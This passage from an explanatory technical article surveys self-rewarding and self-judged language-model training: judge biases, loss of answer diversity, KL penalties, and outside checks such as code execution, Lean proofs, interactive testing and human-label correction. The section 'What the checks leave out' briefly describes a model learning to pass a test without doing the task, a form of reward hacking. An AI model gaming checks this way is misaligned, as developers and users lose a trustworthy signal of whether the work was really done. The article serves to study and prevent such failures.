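The order of the answers hardly matters with the large quality gap, but with the small one it matters more than quality, and a judge that sees the better answer second usually picks the worse one. This fits the SAGE results, where order reversals were more common when one model wrote all the candidates. In the invented example, shuffling the order would still leave 43 per cent of the training pairs with the worse answer marked as preferred.

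If the judge gives the bonus to the longer answer instead, shuffling doesn't help. A longer, slightly worse answer wins 62 per cent of its comparisons. The judge's bias therefore has most influence when the candidates are close in quality.

In a vote, narrowing appears as rising agreement, which a developer can easily mistake for well-founded confidence. The GRPO update also becomes lopsided. When a fraction f of the answers agree, each dissenting answer receives

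$$-\sqrt{\frac{f}{1-f}}$$

If 63 of 64 attempts give £96, each gets a boost of only 0.13, while the single £100 gets a penalty of 7.9. The penalty grows as minority answers become rarer, and *JURY-RL* (2026) identifies this as a cause of entropy collapse.

### Higher accuracy from fewer different answers

In *Progress or Regress?*, an early demonstration of the trade-off, Wu, Li and Liu (2025) trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the models' own answers for up to five rounds. An answer key labelled each answer right or wrong, so the models didn't judge themselves. Single-answer accuracy generally rose. Mistral 7B, for example, gained 11 points on GSM8K to reach 72.8 per cent. But across Mistral's successive versions, samples of 50 answers per question became less varied in wording, meaning and choice of equations. This happened to right and wrong answers alike, under supervised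 fine-tuning, DPO and a mixture of the two. Wu and colleagues call this combination of higher accuracy and less variety "self-improvement reversal".

The first-round model was also given up to 64 attempts at each question that only later versions had answered correctly. It solved nearly all of them, so further training had mostly made it more likely to give right answers it could already produce. This result is weaker evidence on the multiple-choice test, where 64 attempts would often include the right option by luck.

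Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, found a similar trade-off in a self-judged loop. They trained two Qwen3 models with TTRL on the 30 questions of AIME 2024. The table gives pass@1, then pass@16. Its last column shows their method, EVOL-RL, which adds rewards for variety.

| Model and test | Before | TTRL | EVOL-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, AIME 2024 | 10.0 / 32.4 | 16.7 / 16.7 | 20.6 / 40.9 |
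| 4B, AIME 2025 | 5.5 / 30.0 | 4.6 / 18.5 | 17.1 / 42.0 |
| 8B, AIME 2024 | 12.0 / 39.4 | 20.0 / 20.0 | 25.4 / 38.1 |
| 8B, AIME 2025 | 8.2 / 30.8 | 11.4 / 25.4 | 16.5 / 34.7 |

After TTRL, pass@1 and pass@16 were identical on AIME 2024. The smaller model must have been right every time on five questions and wrong every time on the other 25, so drawing more samples no longer helped.

In a separate run on MATH-500, Zhou and colleagues looked only at questions where the majority was wrong. The share of these questions with at least one correct attempt fell from 45.1 per cent at step 40 of TTRL training to 38.3 per cent at step 105. Part of the fall could have occurred because the model learned to solve the easier questions, which then left the group. With EVOL-RL, however, the share rose from 45.3 to 55.5 per cent, which suggests that TTRL was also removing correct minority answers.

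### Harmless and harmful narrowing

Training is meant to remove some diversity. A model that stops giving £80, £92.16 and £115.20 as the price of the coat has lost only wrong answers. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) separated this kind of loss from other losses of diversity. They sampled 16 answers per prompt from 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published its intermediate stages. On six tasks with checkable answers, they measured how much variety was lost among all the answers and among just the correct ones.

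The share of the loss that remained when only correct answers were counted depended heavily on the task. It was 83 per cent on IFEval's formatting instructions, 57 to 64 per cent in mathematics, 38 per cent on the short programs of MBPP and under 10 per cent on HumanEval. Most of the variety lost on HumanEval therefore consisted of incorrect answers.

Even the loss of correct variants can be worthwhile. On GSM8K, a majority vote raised the base model's accuracy from 56 per cent to about 80 per cent. It added only 0.4 points for Olmo 3 Think, the version trained for long reasoning, because its 16 answers were nearly identical. But Think was already right 93 per cent of the time with a single answer, well above the base model's accuracy with a vote.

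The loss is harmful when the favoured answer is wrong, or when a task has many good answers. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, voting made every model less accurate. On contested questions of value, Think's answers had 78 per cent less variety than the base model's. Its stories beat the base model's in over 97 per cent of comparisons judged by GPT-4.1 mini, but the effective number of different stories per prompt fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. Someone who reads only one story probably benefits from that change, but a school that asks the model for a hundred essays on later starting times may get the same essay each time.

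Karouzos and colleagues also traced when the losses happened. The Think version lost 62 per cent of the base model's diversity during supervised fine-tuning on two other models' answers, and little afterwards. The Instruct version, whose data came from more sources, lost 38 per cent in fine-tuning and another 23 points in DPO. Versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93 per cent on average, but were much less accurate than Think. The training signals came from outside models and answer-checking programs, so Olmo 3 wasn't trained on its own judgments. These results show that imitating a narrow set of examples can remove more variety than repeated selection does.

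### What a KL penalty preserves

The KL penalty in the idealised update ties the new model to the old one, so it might seem to protect diversity. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, explain why it often doesn't. For any two answers, the idealised update gives

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_2)} \times e^{(q_1 - q_2)/\beta}$$

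Suppose two answers are equally common before training and their marks differ by 0.1. With β = 0.01, training makes the higher-marked answer e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as the other. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty keeps the probability of every answer the old model could give above zero, and concludes that it prevents collapse. Both results are correct, but 64 attempts would include the rarer answer only 0.3 per cent of the time. A larger β would preserve more variety but would slow improvement.

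If two answers get the same mark, the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change. If the old model used one correct method once for every 99 uses of another, the ratio stays 1 to 99, however small β is. Real training may preserve less diversity than this. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a network can often reach high accuracy more easily by concentrating on a few reliable outputs than by keeping all the correct ones in proportion.

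This theory doesn't depend on where the scores come from, so it applies to self-judged training as well as to training with an answer key. In a self-rewarding loop that resets the penalty's reference to the latest model each round, even a large β gradually stops protecting diversity.

### Adding variety to the objective

GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the rewards so that the ideal model uses all good answers equally often. Their method, called MARA, gives a rare good answer a bonus of

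$$\beta \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(\text{common good answer})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\text{rare good answer})}$$

With a ratio of 99 to 1 and β = 0.1, the bonus is 0.46. In the paper's tests on language models and a model that designs molecules, the method increased diversity without a loss of quality. But it requires identifying which answers are good, and if a biased judge does this, the rare wrong answers that the judge approves also get the bonus.

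EVOL-RL keeps the majority vote but varies the size of the reward. Answers that match the majority get between 0.5 and 1, and other answers get between −1 and −0.5. Within each range, answers get more if their reasoning is unlike that of the rest. The method also adds an entropy bonus and permits larger updates in favour of rare, highly rewarded answers. Averaged across all its main tests, it beat TTRL by 5.3 points on pass@1 and 11.8 on pass@16.

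No single part of EVOL-RL explains the gains. When the 4B model was trained on MATH-500, removing the novelty reward cut its pass@16 on AIME 2024 from 43.2 to 27.0 per cent. When it was trained on AIME 2024 instead, the entropy bonus mattered more, and removing it cut pass@1 on AIME 2025 from 17.1 to 6.6 per cent.

An entropy bonus alone has a weaker record. It rewards any variety, including varied mistakes, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites evidence that a fixed-size bonus doesn't prevent collapse. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, found another limit while studying why majority-vote training collapses on large question sets. Because all the questions share some of the network's weights, every question reinforces a general habit, such as favouring one number, while each question's own answer gets only a small share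 of the training.

In Ding's simulations, more questions gave such a habit more time to take over before the individual answers settled. Experiments on a small network showed the same effect, and blocking one shared habit prevented the collapse. Rewarding varied answers across the whole batch also stopped that habit from spreading, but another shared pattern took over and accuracy still suffered.

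### Several models and retained data

Another way to keep variety is to train several different models. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed amount of text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. In each of ten rounds, each copy trained on its share, wrote continuations, and received an equal random share of everything the group had written. Hodel and West measured how well the models predicted human-written text.

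A single model did best over the first two or three rounds, because it had all the data to itself. Over ten rounds, groups of four had the best average, and the best group size kept growing in a longer run. The experiment didn't include any judging or selection of text, so it concerns model collapse, not preference drift. The main models had only about 125 million parameters, and a good prediction score doesn't show that a model's answers are correct. Still, the result is a reason to draw candidates from models with different training data, since one model can supply answers that another has stopped giving.

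Keeping older data has a firmer mathematical basis. Suppose a share s of each round's training data consists of newly selected answers, and the rest comes from a fixed reference set:

$$p_{\text{new}} = (1-s)\, p_{\text{reference}} + s\, p_{\text{selected}}$$

If the new model learns this mixture exactly, no answer's share can fall below (1−s) times its share in the reference set. If s = 1/3 and the correct price, £100, makes up 35 per cent of the reference set, its share can't fall below 23 per cent. The same limit applies to wrong answers, so if £96 makes up 45 per cent of the reference set, its share can't fall below 30 per cent.

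Ferbach and colleagues proved that training on a mixture of old and selected data still raises average judged quality above its starting level. They also proved a limit on how far the model can move from the reference, but only when the share of selected data, s, is less than 1/K, where K is the number of candidates the judge picks from. With four candidates, more than three quarters of the data must be old. In their image experiment, a mixture of two thirds real and one third selected images kept the ten classes roughly equal, while the average score rose and then levelled off.

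The reference set can contain human work or the original model's outputs. The model's outputs cost less, but they preserve only what it could already write. Human-written answers can add solutions it would never have produced. Hodel and West saw less decay when they replaced 10 per cent of each round's text with human writing, although the number of models made a bigger difference.

### A better pool with the same judge

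Selection gives a right answer only if the pool contains one and the judge picks it:

$$P(\text{right answer selected}) = \text{pass@}k \times P(\text{judge picks it} \mid \text{pool contains it})$$

If training for diversity raises pass@16 from 50 to 80 per cent, and the judge finds a right answer half the time when there is one, the success rate rises from 25 to 40 per cent even though the judge is no better than before. The judge may even find a right answer less often when there is one, because a more varied pool can also contain more of the long, wrong answers that a biased judge prefers.

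A vote has the same limitation. If diversity training increases the number of attempts that reach the correct answer, £100, from one in 64 to ten, the wrong answer, £96, can still win with the other 54. EVOL-RL would then reward every £96 answer more than every £100 answer, because its scoring never ranks novelty above agreement with the majority. Diversity training only keeps the correct answer available for a later check.

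As a model becomes less likely to write an alternative, it can also become worse at recognising it. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side of everyday questions about values, such as individual freedom versus loyalty to a group. The experimenters chose the side, so the models weren't judging themselves. The models soon took that side by default, as intended. With more training, they also became worse at answering from the other side when told to, mostly because they could no longer tell which of two answers expressed it.

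Dierking and colleagues then trained the models only on questions about which answer matched which view. This restored much of the lost ability and left the models' default answers mostly unchanged. Recognising a point of view is easier to define than recognising a good essay, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about judges of quality. It does suggest recognition needs its own training, which in this case used questions whose right answers the experimenters already knew.

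## Tying comparisons to outside evidence

A judge that shares the candidates' mistakes gets no new information from rereading the same text. Developers can add information by running a program, checking a proof, supplying a correct answer, operating the finished product or asking a person.

### Votes weighted by a program's output

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) adds a check to TTRL, which trains a model on its own majority votes. The paper found that wrong answers won the vote much more often as the mathematics tests got harder. Its method, T³RL, tries to catch these false majorities before the model trains on them as pseudo-labels.

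1. A second model, the verifier, reads the question and one attempt, then writes a short Python program to recompute the answer.
2. A code interpreter runs the program.
3. If the output matches the attempt's final answer, the attempt counts as verified.
4. Each verified attempt gets ω votes and each unverified one gets a single vote.

The score of an answer is therefore

$$\text{score}(a) = u_a + \omega v_a$$

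where u_a and v_a are its numbers of unverified and verified attempts. The top-scoring answer becomes the pseudo-label, and training continues as in TTRL.

Suppose six of ten attempts at the coat question give £96 and four give £100. The verifier's programs divide 96 by 1.2 × 0.8 and print 100, so the four correct attempts pass. With ω = 5, £100 wins by 20 votes to 6. It would still win, by 20 to 18, if three of the £96 attempts also passed by mistake, but it would lose if four did.

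A very lopsided vote is harder to reverse. If 58 of 64 attempts give £96, a weight of 5 gives the six correct attempts only 30 votes, even when all of them pass. A weight of 10 would give them 60, enough to win. But a weight of 5 worked best in the experiments, even though it leaves the strongest false majorities in place. Both a weight of 10 and a rule that counted only verified attempts lowered accuracy. Liao and colleagues attribute this to the verifier's own errors, which matter more as its weight rises.

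These are the accuracies after training with TTRL and then with T³RL:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.8 → 20.8 | 48.9 → 50.9 | 73.0 → 74.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36.4 → 40.0 | 71.7 → 74.2 | 88.4 → 89.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.3 → 17.1 | 31.3 → 34.2 | 61.6 → 63.3 |

T³RL scored higher in all 15 combinations of five models and three tests. That consistency is better evidence than the size of any single gain, because many of the gains on MATH-500 are smaller than the variation between runs, and five points on AIME 2024 is only one and a half questions.

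Running the code accounts for only part of the gain. When a verifier the same size as the trained model checked the attempts without running code, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 18.3 per cent on AIME 2024, halfway between the two results in the table. Letting the trained model, rather than the verifier, call the interpreter while it answered gave worse results than plain TTRL, probably because mistakes in its code got mixed up with mistakes in its reasoning.

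The verifier has to be competent, because the interpreter checks only the arithmetic it receives. A verifier that wrongly treats the two price changes as cancelling out will write a program that prints 96. With a verifier of half a billion parameters, T³RL averaged 14.3 per cent on the three tests, below TTRL's 15.7 per cent. The small verifier often failed to follow its instructions and copied the attempt's answer into a print command, so the program's output matched the attempt whether or not the answer was right.

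### Votes that need a proof

A formal proof is a stricter check than a recomputed answer. Lean is a programming language for mathematics, and its core program accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. In *JURY-RL*, a model writes eight answers to a question, a script finds the most frequent one, and a verification system tries to prove that this answer is correct. Checking only the most frequent answer reduces the computation needed.

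The system translates the question and its most common answer into Lean, compares the translation with the original, and searches for a proof. If it finds one, answers that match the most common answer get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. A failed search is ambiguous, because the answer may be wrong or the system may have failed to translate or prove a correct one. Rewarding the most common answer anyway would reinforce it even when it is wrong, while giving every answer zero would teach the model nothing from that question.

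JURY-RL's solution is in effect a second vote, among the dissenters:

$$r = \begin{cases} -c\alpha + c\alpha^2 & \text{for the leading answer} \\ \alpha(z - \bar{z}) + c\alpha^2 & \text{for any other answer} \end{cases}$$

Here α is the leading answer's share of the votes. For each dissenting attempt, z is the share of the other dissenting attempts that gave the same answer, and z̄ is the average of z. The constant c, set to 0.01 in the experiments, controls the penalty for the leading answer.

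Say the right answer is £100, but £96 comes up four times, £100 three times and £80 once, and the system can't prove £96. Each £100 attempt agrees with two of the other three attempts that didn't give £96, so its z is 0.67. The £80 attempt agrees with none, so its z is 0, and the average across the four is 0.5. The rewards are then +0.086 for £100, −0.0025 for £96 and −0.248 for £80, which moves the model towards the right answer. But if the counts for £100 and £96 are swapped and the system fails to prove £100, £96 gets the +0.086. The runner-up hasn't been proved either, so the fallback can reward a wrong answer whenever the system fails to prove a right one.

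On the training questions, the system accepted 88.0 per cent of the correct answers it checked, and 84.5 per cent of the answers it accepted were correct. A language-model judge accepted 96.1 per cent of the correct answers, but only 75.9 per cent of the answers it accepted were correct. The system's false approvals come from the steps before Lean checks the proof, since a valid proof of a mistranslated question doesn't show that the answer to the original question is right.

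*JURY-RL* reports averages over nine tests of mathematics, programming and general ability, after training on mathematics problems:

| Training reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 28.0% | 29.5% |
| Majority vote | 32.6% | 30.9% | 41.4% |
| Language-model judge | 34.0% | 30.9% | 41.6% |
| JURY-RL | 35.4% | 31.9% | 43.9% |
| True answers | 35.6% | 31.5% | 43.9% |

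On these averages, training on proof-checked votes did about as well as training on true answers. It also preserved more variety, with a higher mathematics pass@k for all three models.

One control experiment is a reason for caution. It kept the proof check but rewarded the majority answer when the check failed. The majority answer is also rewarded when the check succeeds, so the reward is the same as in an ordinary majority vote. Yet Qwen2.5-7B averaged 34.2 per cent in the control and 41.4 per cent with the ordinary vote. *JURY-RL* attributes the drop to the reinforcement of unproven majorities, but both versions reinforce them equally. The drop is more likely due to chance differences between training runs or some other difference in the set-up. It is nearly three times JURY-RL's lead over majority voting on that model, though the lead is more credible because it appears on all three models.

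### Comparing attempts with the same test result

Tests give a reliable but coarse signal. If four attempts to fix a software bug all fail, each gets a reward of 0, and the model learns nothing even if one of them came close. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use the model's own comparisons to tell such attempts apart, but the comparisons can't override the test result.

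The method, Behavioral Self-Rewarding, separates the attempts at each task into passes and failures, and the model compares pairs only within a group. Between two failures, it picks the one that made more useful progress, for example by searching the right part of the code, and labels its preference slight, clear or strong. Between two passes, it looks for an efficient, targeted fix. When judging, the model reads the actions and their results, but not the reasoning it wrote during the attempts.

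A Bradley–Terry fit turns the verdicts into scores, with stronger preferences counting for more. A script then converts each score into a number q between −1 and 1, and the rewards are

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + a_1 q & \text{if the attempt passes} \\ a_0 q & \text{if it fails} \end{cases}$$

The lowest possible reward for a pass is 1 − a₁, and the highest for a failure is a₀. As long as a₀ + a₁ is less than 1, every pass gets a higher reward than every failure. In the main experiments a₀ was 0.15 and a₁ was 0, so the comparisons affected only the rewards for failures.

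Suppose a model makes four attempts at fixing a bug. A passes the tests. B finds the faulty function, but its fix misses one case. C reads the right file but edits the wrong one. D repeats the same command until it runs out of steps. The judge prefers B to C and D, and C to D, so the fitted scores are 1 for B, 0 for C and −1 for D. The script ignores scores close to the group's average, so C's reward stays at 0.

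| Attempt | Test result | Reward from the test | Reward with comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | 1 | 1 |
| B | Fail | 0 | 0.15 |
| C | Fail | 0 | 0 |
| D | Fail | 0 | −0.15 |

If the judge wrongly put D first, D would get at most 0.15 and would still rank far below A.

This guarantee covers the order of the rewards, but not the size of the update. Suppose all four attempts fail, and their rewards are 0.15, 0, 0 and −0.15. GRPO divides by the group's spread, which turns the favourite's 0.15 into a boost of 1.41. A single pass among three failures would get 1.73 from the test alone. When no attempt passes, the judge's preference can therefore move the model almost as strongly as a passed test would, and a bias towards tidy-looking failures could grow. Wu and colleagues also describe an update that subtracts the average reward of the other attempts and doesn't divide by the spread,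 which would give boosts of 0.2 and 1 in these two cases.

Qwen3-14B, trained for 400 steps, solved 34.7 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, compared with 32.1 per cent when it trained on test results alone. On a second set, SWE-bench-Live Lite, its score rose from 6.3 to 8.1 per cent. Qwen3-32B gained only 1.1 points on SWE-bench Verified, which is within the variation between evaluation runs. Random bonuses of the same size didn't reproduce the improvement, so the model's preferences among its failures carried some information.

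### Reference answers

In Behavioral Self-Rewarding, some of that information may have come from outside the model. During training, the judge also saw a known solution to the bug, called a reference patch, that the model never saw while trying to fix it. The results therefore can't show how well the model would have ranked its failures without the patch.

A reference answer makes judging easier because the judge can look for a match instead of solving the problem. Even a model that would approve £96 without a reference can easily detect the mismatch with a reference answer of £100. So references help most on questions the judge would otherwise get wrong.

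In one comparison in *JURY-RL*, a teacher model wrote the reference answers used for training. The three models in the table above then averaged 35.1, 32.0 and 41.8 per cent. These averages are higher than those from training with the language-model judge, by about a point on the two smaller models and by 0.2 points on Qwen2.5-7B. Training Qwen2.5-7B with true answers added another two points. A model-written reference can be wrong, and it is only as independent as the model that wrote it.

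A wrong reference can be worse than none. Suppose a judge is right on 80 per cent of pairs without a reference, but always picks the candidate that matches the reference when it has one. If the wrong references match the wrong candidates, the judge's accuracy equals the share of references that are right. It would rise to 95 per cent if 95 per cent of the references were right, but fall to 70 per cent if only 70 per cent were. Adding more judges wouldn't fix this, because they would all read the same wrong reference. The error would also recur in every round of training.

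Reference answers work less well for the essay on school hours, because a judge that rewards similarity to one would mark down a different but equally good argument.

### Judging a website by using it

Even when a website or game has no reference solution, a judge can learn more about it by trying it out. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) had a model open each application, interact with it for up to 30 steps by clicking, typing and pressing keys, and record what happened. A judge then saw that record along with the code.

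Chi and colleagues tested this on 6,858 pairs of websites from which users had already chosen a favourite. Gemini 3 Flash predicted the choice 65.6 per cent of the time from the code, 67.6 per cent with a screenshot added, and 69.1 per cent with the record of use. But GPT-5.6 Luna did no better with the record than with the code alone. Chi and colleagues suspect that this model uses images poorly.

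A second test depended less on taste. It used 412 requirements for games, such as "the player must be able to stand on platforms", which human annotators had confirmed as working or broken. With GPT-5.6 Sol, playing the game raised the share of broken requirements that the judge identified from 63.0 to 71.1 per cent. The share of working requirements it identified rose only from 91.0 to 92.1 per cent. Playing therefore helped mainly by exposing faults that were not apparent from the code.

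Playing the games also helped with repeated revision. Luna tried up to five times to repair each broken game, checking its own work after each attempt. Sol judged that Luna fixed 75.5 per cent of the broken requirements when it could play the games and 55.4 per cent when it could only read the code. The success rate Luna reported was also closer to Sol's when Luna played. Sol misses nearly three in ten broken requirements, so the true repair rates may be lower. The advantage of playing remained when Sol judged the repairs from the code alone.

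Chi and colleagues then trained a reward model, a network that predicts which website people prefer, on 20,160 human choices. This model was given only the record of use. They used it to train Qwen3.5-9B to build websites, and trained another copy of Qwen3.5-9B using a reward model that was given only the code. The first copy wrote 35.7 per cent less code than the second, and 11.5 per cent of its websites failed to build, compared with 18.7 per cent for the second. A judge that isn't given the code can't favour long code directly, so changing a judge's input can remove a bias that a warning in the prompt might not.

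Among websites that worked, an automatic judge gave the new model a win rate 6.7 points higher than the original's. Each trained model scored best on the reward model used to train it, so neither of those scores was a fair test of quality.

Having a model choose every click is expensive, so the training runs used random clicks on buttons and other likely targets instead. Random clicks work tolerably on shops and company pages but not on games. A model that uses the application can also make mistakes. Chi and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, WebDevJudge, in which an interactive judge made errors in planning and execution and so did worse than the best judges that didn't use the websites.

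### Correcting model verdicts with human labels

People can judge things that no program can check, but their time is expensive. A developer can ask them to judge a small random sample and use it to correct a much larger set of model verdicts. This method is called prediction-powered inference. To estimate how often a new model's answers beat the old model's, the formula is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \left[y_j - f(x_j)\right]$$

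Here f is 1 if the model judge prefers the new answer and 0 if it prefers the old one, and y is defined the same way for the human verdict. The first term is the average of f over N pairs without human labels. The second is the judge's average error on n pairs that people also judged.

Suppose the judge prefers the new model in 70 per cent of 10,000 pairs. The judge and people also compare another 400 pairs, chosen at random from the same source, and disagree on 40. In 35 of those, the judge chose the new model's answer and the person chose the old model's, while in the other five the choices were reversed. The correction is (5 − 35)/400, or −7.5 percentage points, so the corrected win rate is 62.5 per cent.

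The standard error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(f)}{N} + \frac{\text{Var}(y - f)}{n}}$$

which gives a 95 per cent margin of about 3.1 points. The 400 human labels alone would give a margin of 4.7 points, and matching 3.1 would take around 900 of them. Without the correction, the 10,000 model verdicts have a margin of only 0.9 points, but around the wrong number.

The saving depends on the judge usually agreeing with people. If the judge and people disagreed on a quarter of the pairs in this example, the corrected estimate would be slightly less precise than the human labels alone. Gemini 3 Flash disagreed with users on about 31 per cent of the website pairs, even when it had the record of use. For a judge like that, a developer can multiply f by a weight below 1 in both terms. This keeps the estimate unbiased and reduces the noise the judge adds.

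A related correction suits judges that pass or fail single answers. If the judge passes a share t of good answers and a share s of bad ones, and passes a share m overall, then the true share of good answers is

$$p = \frac{m - s}{t - s}$$

With t = 0.9, s = 0.3 and m = 0.66, the true share is 60 per cent. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses these two error rates in a statistical estimate, and includes a version for judges that are more reliable on some kinds of output than on others.

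The human sample has to come from the answers under evaluation. In the earlier example of a judge that overrates long essays, the average error grew from 0.4 to 1.8 points, so a correction measured in the first round would leave 1.4 points of error by the end.

These methods also correct only an average. They can show that the judge favours the new model by 7.5 points, but not which of the 10,000 verdicts are wrong, so they are better for measuring drift than for cleaning up training pairs. A developer could train the judge on the human labels instead, but Feng and colleagues warn that such judges inherit the biases and inconsistencies of the people who labelled the data. The corrected estimate has the same limit, because the correction moves it towards people's verdicts even where those are mistaken.

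### What the checks leave out

Tests protect only the qualities they check, so a patch may pass all of a project's tests and still break a feature that nobody thought to test. Behavioral Self-Rewarding would rank that patch above every failed attempt. In its main setting, it also wouldn't rank the patch below a cleaner one that passed, because the judge compared only failed attempts.

Training can also damage skills that the check doesn't test. When Llama 3.2 3B trained on mathematics with proof-checked votes, its score on IFEval's formatting instructions fell from 54.4 to 50.1 per cent. Training on the true answers instead lowered it to 50.2 per cent, so a perfect mathematics check would not have prevented the loss. The side effects can also be good. The same proof-checked training raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects, from 44.0 to 50.0 per cent.

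A model may also learn to pass a check without doing the task. If the only test for a pricing program is a coat that should cost £96, a program that returns £96 for every input will pass. Testing many varied inputs that are hidden from the model makes this harder, but someone has to write those tests and decide what they should cover.

Judges can find it harder to decide what to check than to check it. When Chi and colleagues gave their judges a list of requirements, the judges could verify most of them. They had much more trouble when they had to find the broken requirements themselves, whether or not they could play the game.

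Open-ended work has the fewest outside checks. For the essay on school hours, a program can count the words, and a search can confirm that the cited studies exist and support the claims. No program can test whether the argument is fair or the evidence well chosen. If a developer checks only the facts and leaves the rest to a biased judge, the essays may become more accurate while their style and argument drift towards what the judge prefers.

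## Fixed references, mixed panels and monitoring

Experts can judge work like the essay on school hours, but they can read only a few of the thousands of essays in a training run. A developer can still limit how far training moves the model, use several judges, and check regularly for drift. These methods add little outside evidence, so most of them average a bias with other biases or slow its growth, and few remove it.

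### Keeping the original model as the reference

The KL penalty in the idealised update keeps the new model close to a reference model, and the developer has to choose which one. If the reference is always the original model π₀ and the judge never changes, the ideal model after any number of rounds is

$$\pi_T(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{q(y)/\beta}$$

If the latest model becomes the reference after each round, the ideal model after T rounds is

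$$\pi_T(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{Tq(y)/\beta}$$

In the earlier example of three rounds with a biased judge, the reference was renewed each round. After ten such rounds, only 12 per cent of the answers would be correct, and nearly all the others would be long and wrong. With a frozen reference, the shares would stay at their first-round values, 41.6 per cent correct and 50.8 per cent long and wrong, however long training continued. Freezing the reference therefore caps the damage from a bias but does not remove it.

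The cap also limits real improvement, because the penalty depends only on how far the model has moved, not on whether the change is good. Suppose the judge is perfect, giving 1 to right answers and 0 to wrong ones, and the model starts out answering correctly 40 per cent of the time. With β = 1 and a frozen reference, accuracy rises to 64 per cent and stops. Renewing the reference each round would raise it to 93 per cent after three rounds. Lowering β to 1/3 would achieve the same with a frozen reference, but it would also allow the biased judge's errors to cause as much damage as three rounds with a renewed reference.

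The cap may be too loose to matter when β is small, as the earlier calculation with two nearly equal marks showed. The cap also depends on the judge's current marks, so a model that judges itself can keep drifting towards whatever its latest version prefers.

### Frozen judges and opponents

A frozen judge prevents that second problem. The developer keeps a copy of the original model for judging and trains only the writer. In the earlier example, the judge's two-point bonus for long essays can't grow, but the writer can still learn to earn it more often. Freezing the judge therefore slows drift and limits its size, but the original bias remains.

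But a frozen judge can't improve, whereas the judge trained by Yuan and colleagues seemed to. It may also miss a larger share of the writer's remaining mistakes as the writer gets better.

Pairwise comparisons have a fixed reference when the judge compares each new model's answers with those of the same frozen model. In the earlier cycle of three essays, every revision beat the version before it. When each revision is instead compared with the starting essay, C, B wins, A loses and the final C ties, so the lack of progress is obvious.

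Freezing the opponent doesn't remove the judge's bias, because longer answers can beat a frozen opponent too. The opponent also becomes less useful as the model improves. A Bradley–Terry lead of 5 gives a win rate of 99.3 per cent and a lead of 6 gives 99.8, so further progress barely changes the win rate. If the win is also the training reward, nearly every answer gets the same reward and learning slows. The developer then needs a stronger opponent, and has to test some models against both opponents to put the old and new results on the same scale.

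### CREAM and disagreement between successive judges

Another approach is to train less strongly on unreliable verdicts. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) uses the model from the previous round as a second judge. Each round has four steps.

1. The current model writes five answers to each prompt.
2. The current model and its predecessor each rank the answers. No judging prompt is involved, because an answer's reward is how much its log-probability has risen since the original model.
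3. A script finds C, the share of answer pairs that both rankings put in the same order, averaged over all the prompts.
4. The current model's best and worst answers form a DPO pair, which enters training with weight C in its original order and 1 − C in reverse.

If x is β[Δ⁺ − Δ⁻], the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss, the new loss is

$$L = -C \log \sigma(x) - (1-C) \log \sigma(-x)$$

The loss is lowest when σ(x) = C. If the two judges agree on 80 per cent of pairs, training moves the model towards a preference of 80 to 20 and no stronger. Ordinary DPO has no such stopping point. At C = 0.5 the best x is zero, so the model learns nothing from the verdicts. Because C is an average over all prompts, every pair in a round gets the same weight. CREAM can therefore reduce the influence of a whole round, but not of the doubtful pairs alone.

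Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama 3 on about 3,400 human-written examples, then ran five rounds with and without this change. The table gives average accuracy on five tests of science, common sense and mathematics.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-rewarding | 80.2% | 81.0% | 80.7% | 79.3% | 75.6% | 68.6% |
| CREAM | 80.2% | 81.7% | 83.4% | 83.7% | 83.1% | 82.7% |

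The plain loop improved for one round but ended almost 12 points below its starting accuracy, which shows that an early gain can be misleading. CREAM prevented that collapse, though its accuracy also fell slightly after the third round.

With the weaker Llama 2, two plain rounds lowered accuracy from 49.4 to 40.1 per cent, while CREAM raised it to 50.5. Replacing the measured C with a fixed, hand-tuned weight gave 50.0, so most of the protection came from softening the verdicts. On Llama 3, the fixed weight reached 81.3 per cent after two rounds and CREAM 83.4, so measured agreement seems to have helped there. A penalty for moving the two answers' probabilities apart, relative to a reference model, left Llama 2 at 48.1 per cent, which prevented most of the loss but produced no improvement. An outside reward model, helped by the correct labels for the tasks, raised Llama 2 to 59.4 per cent.

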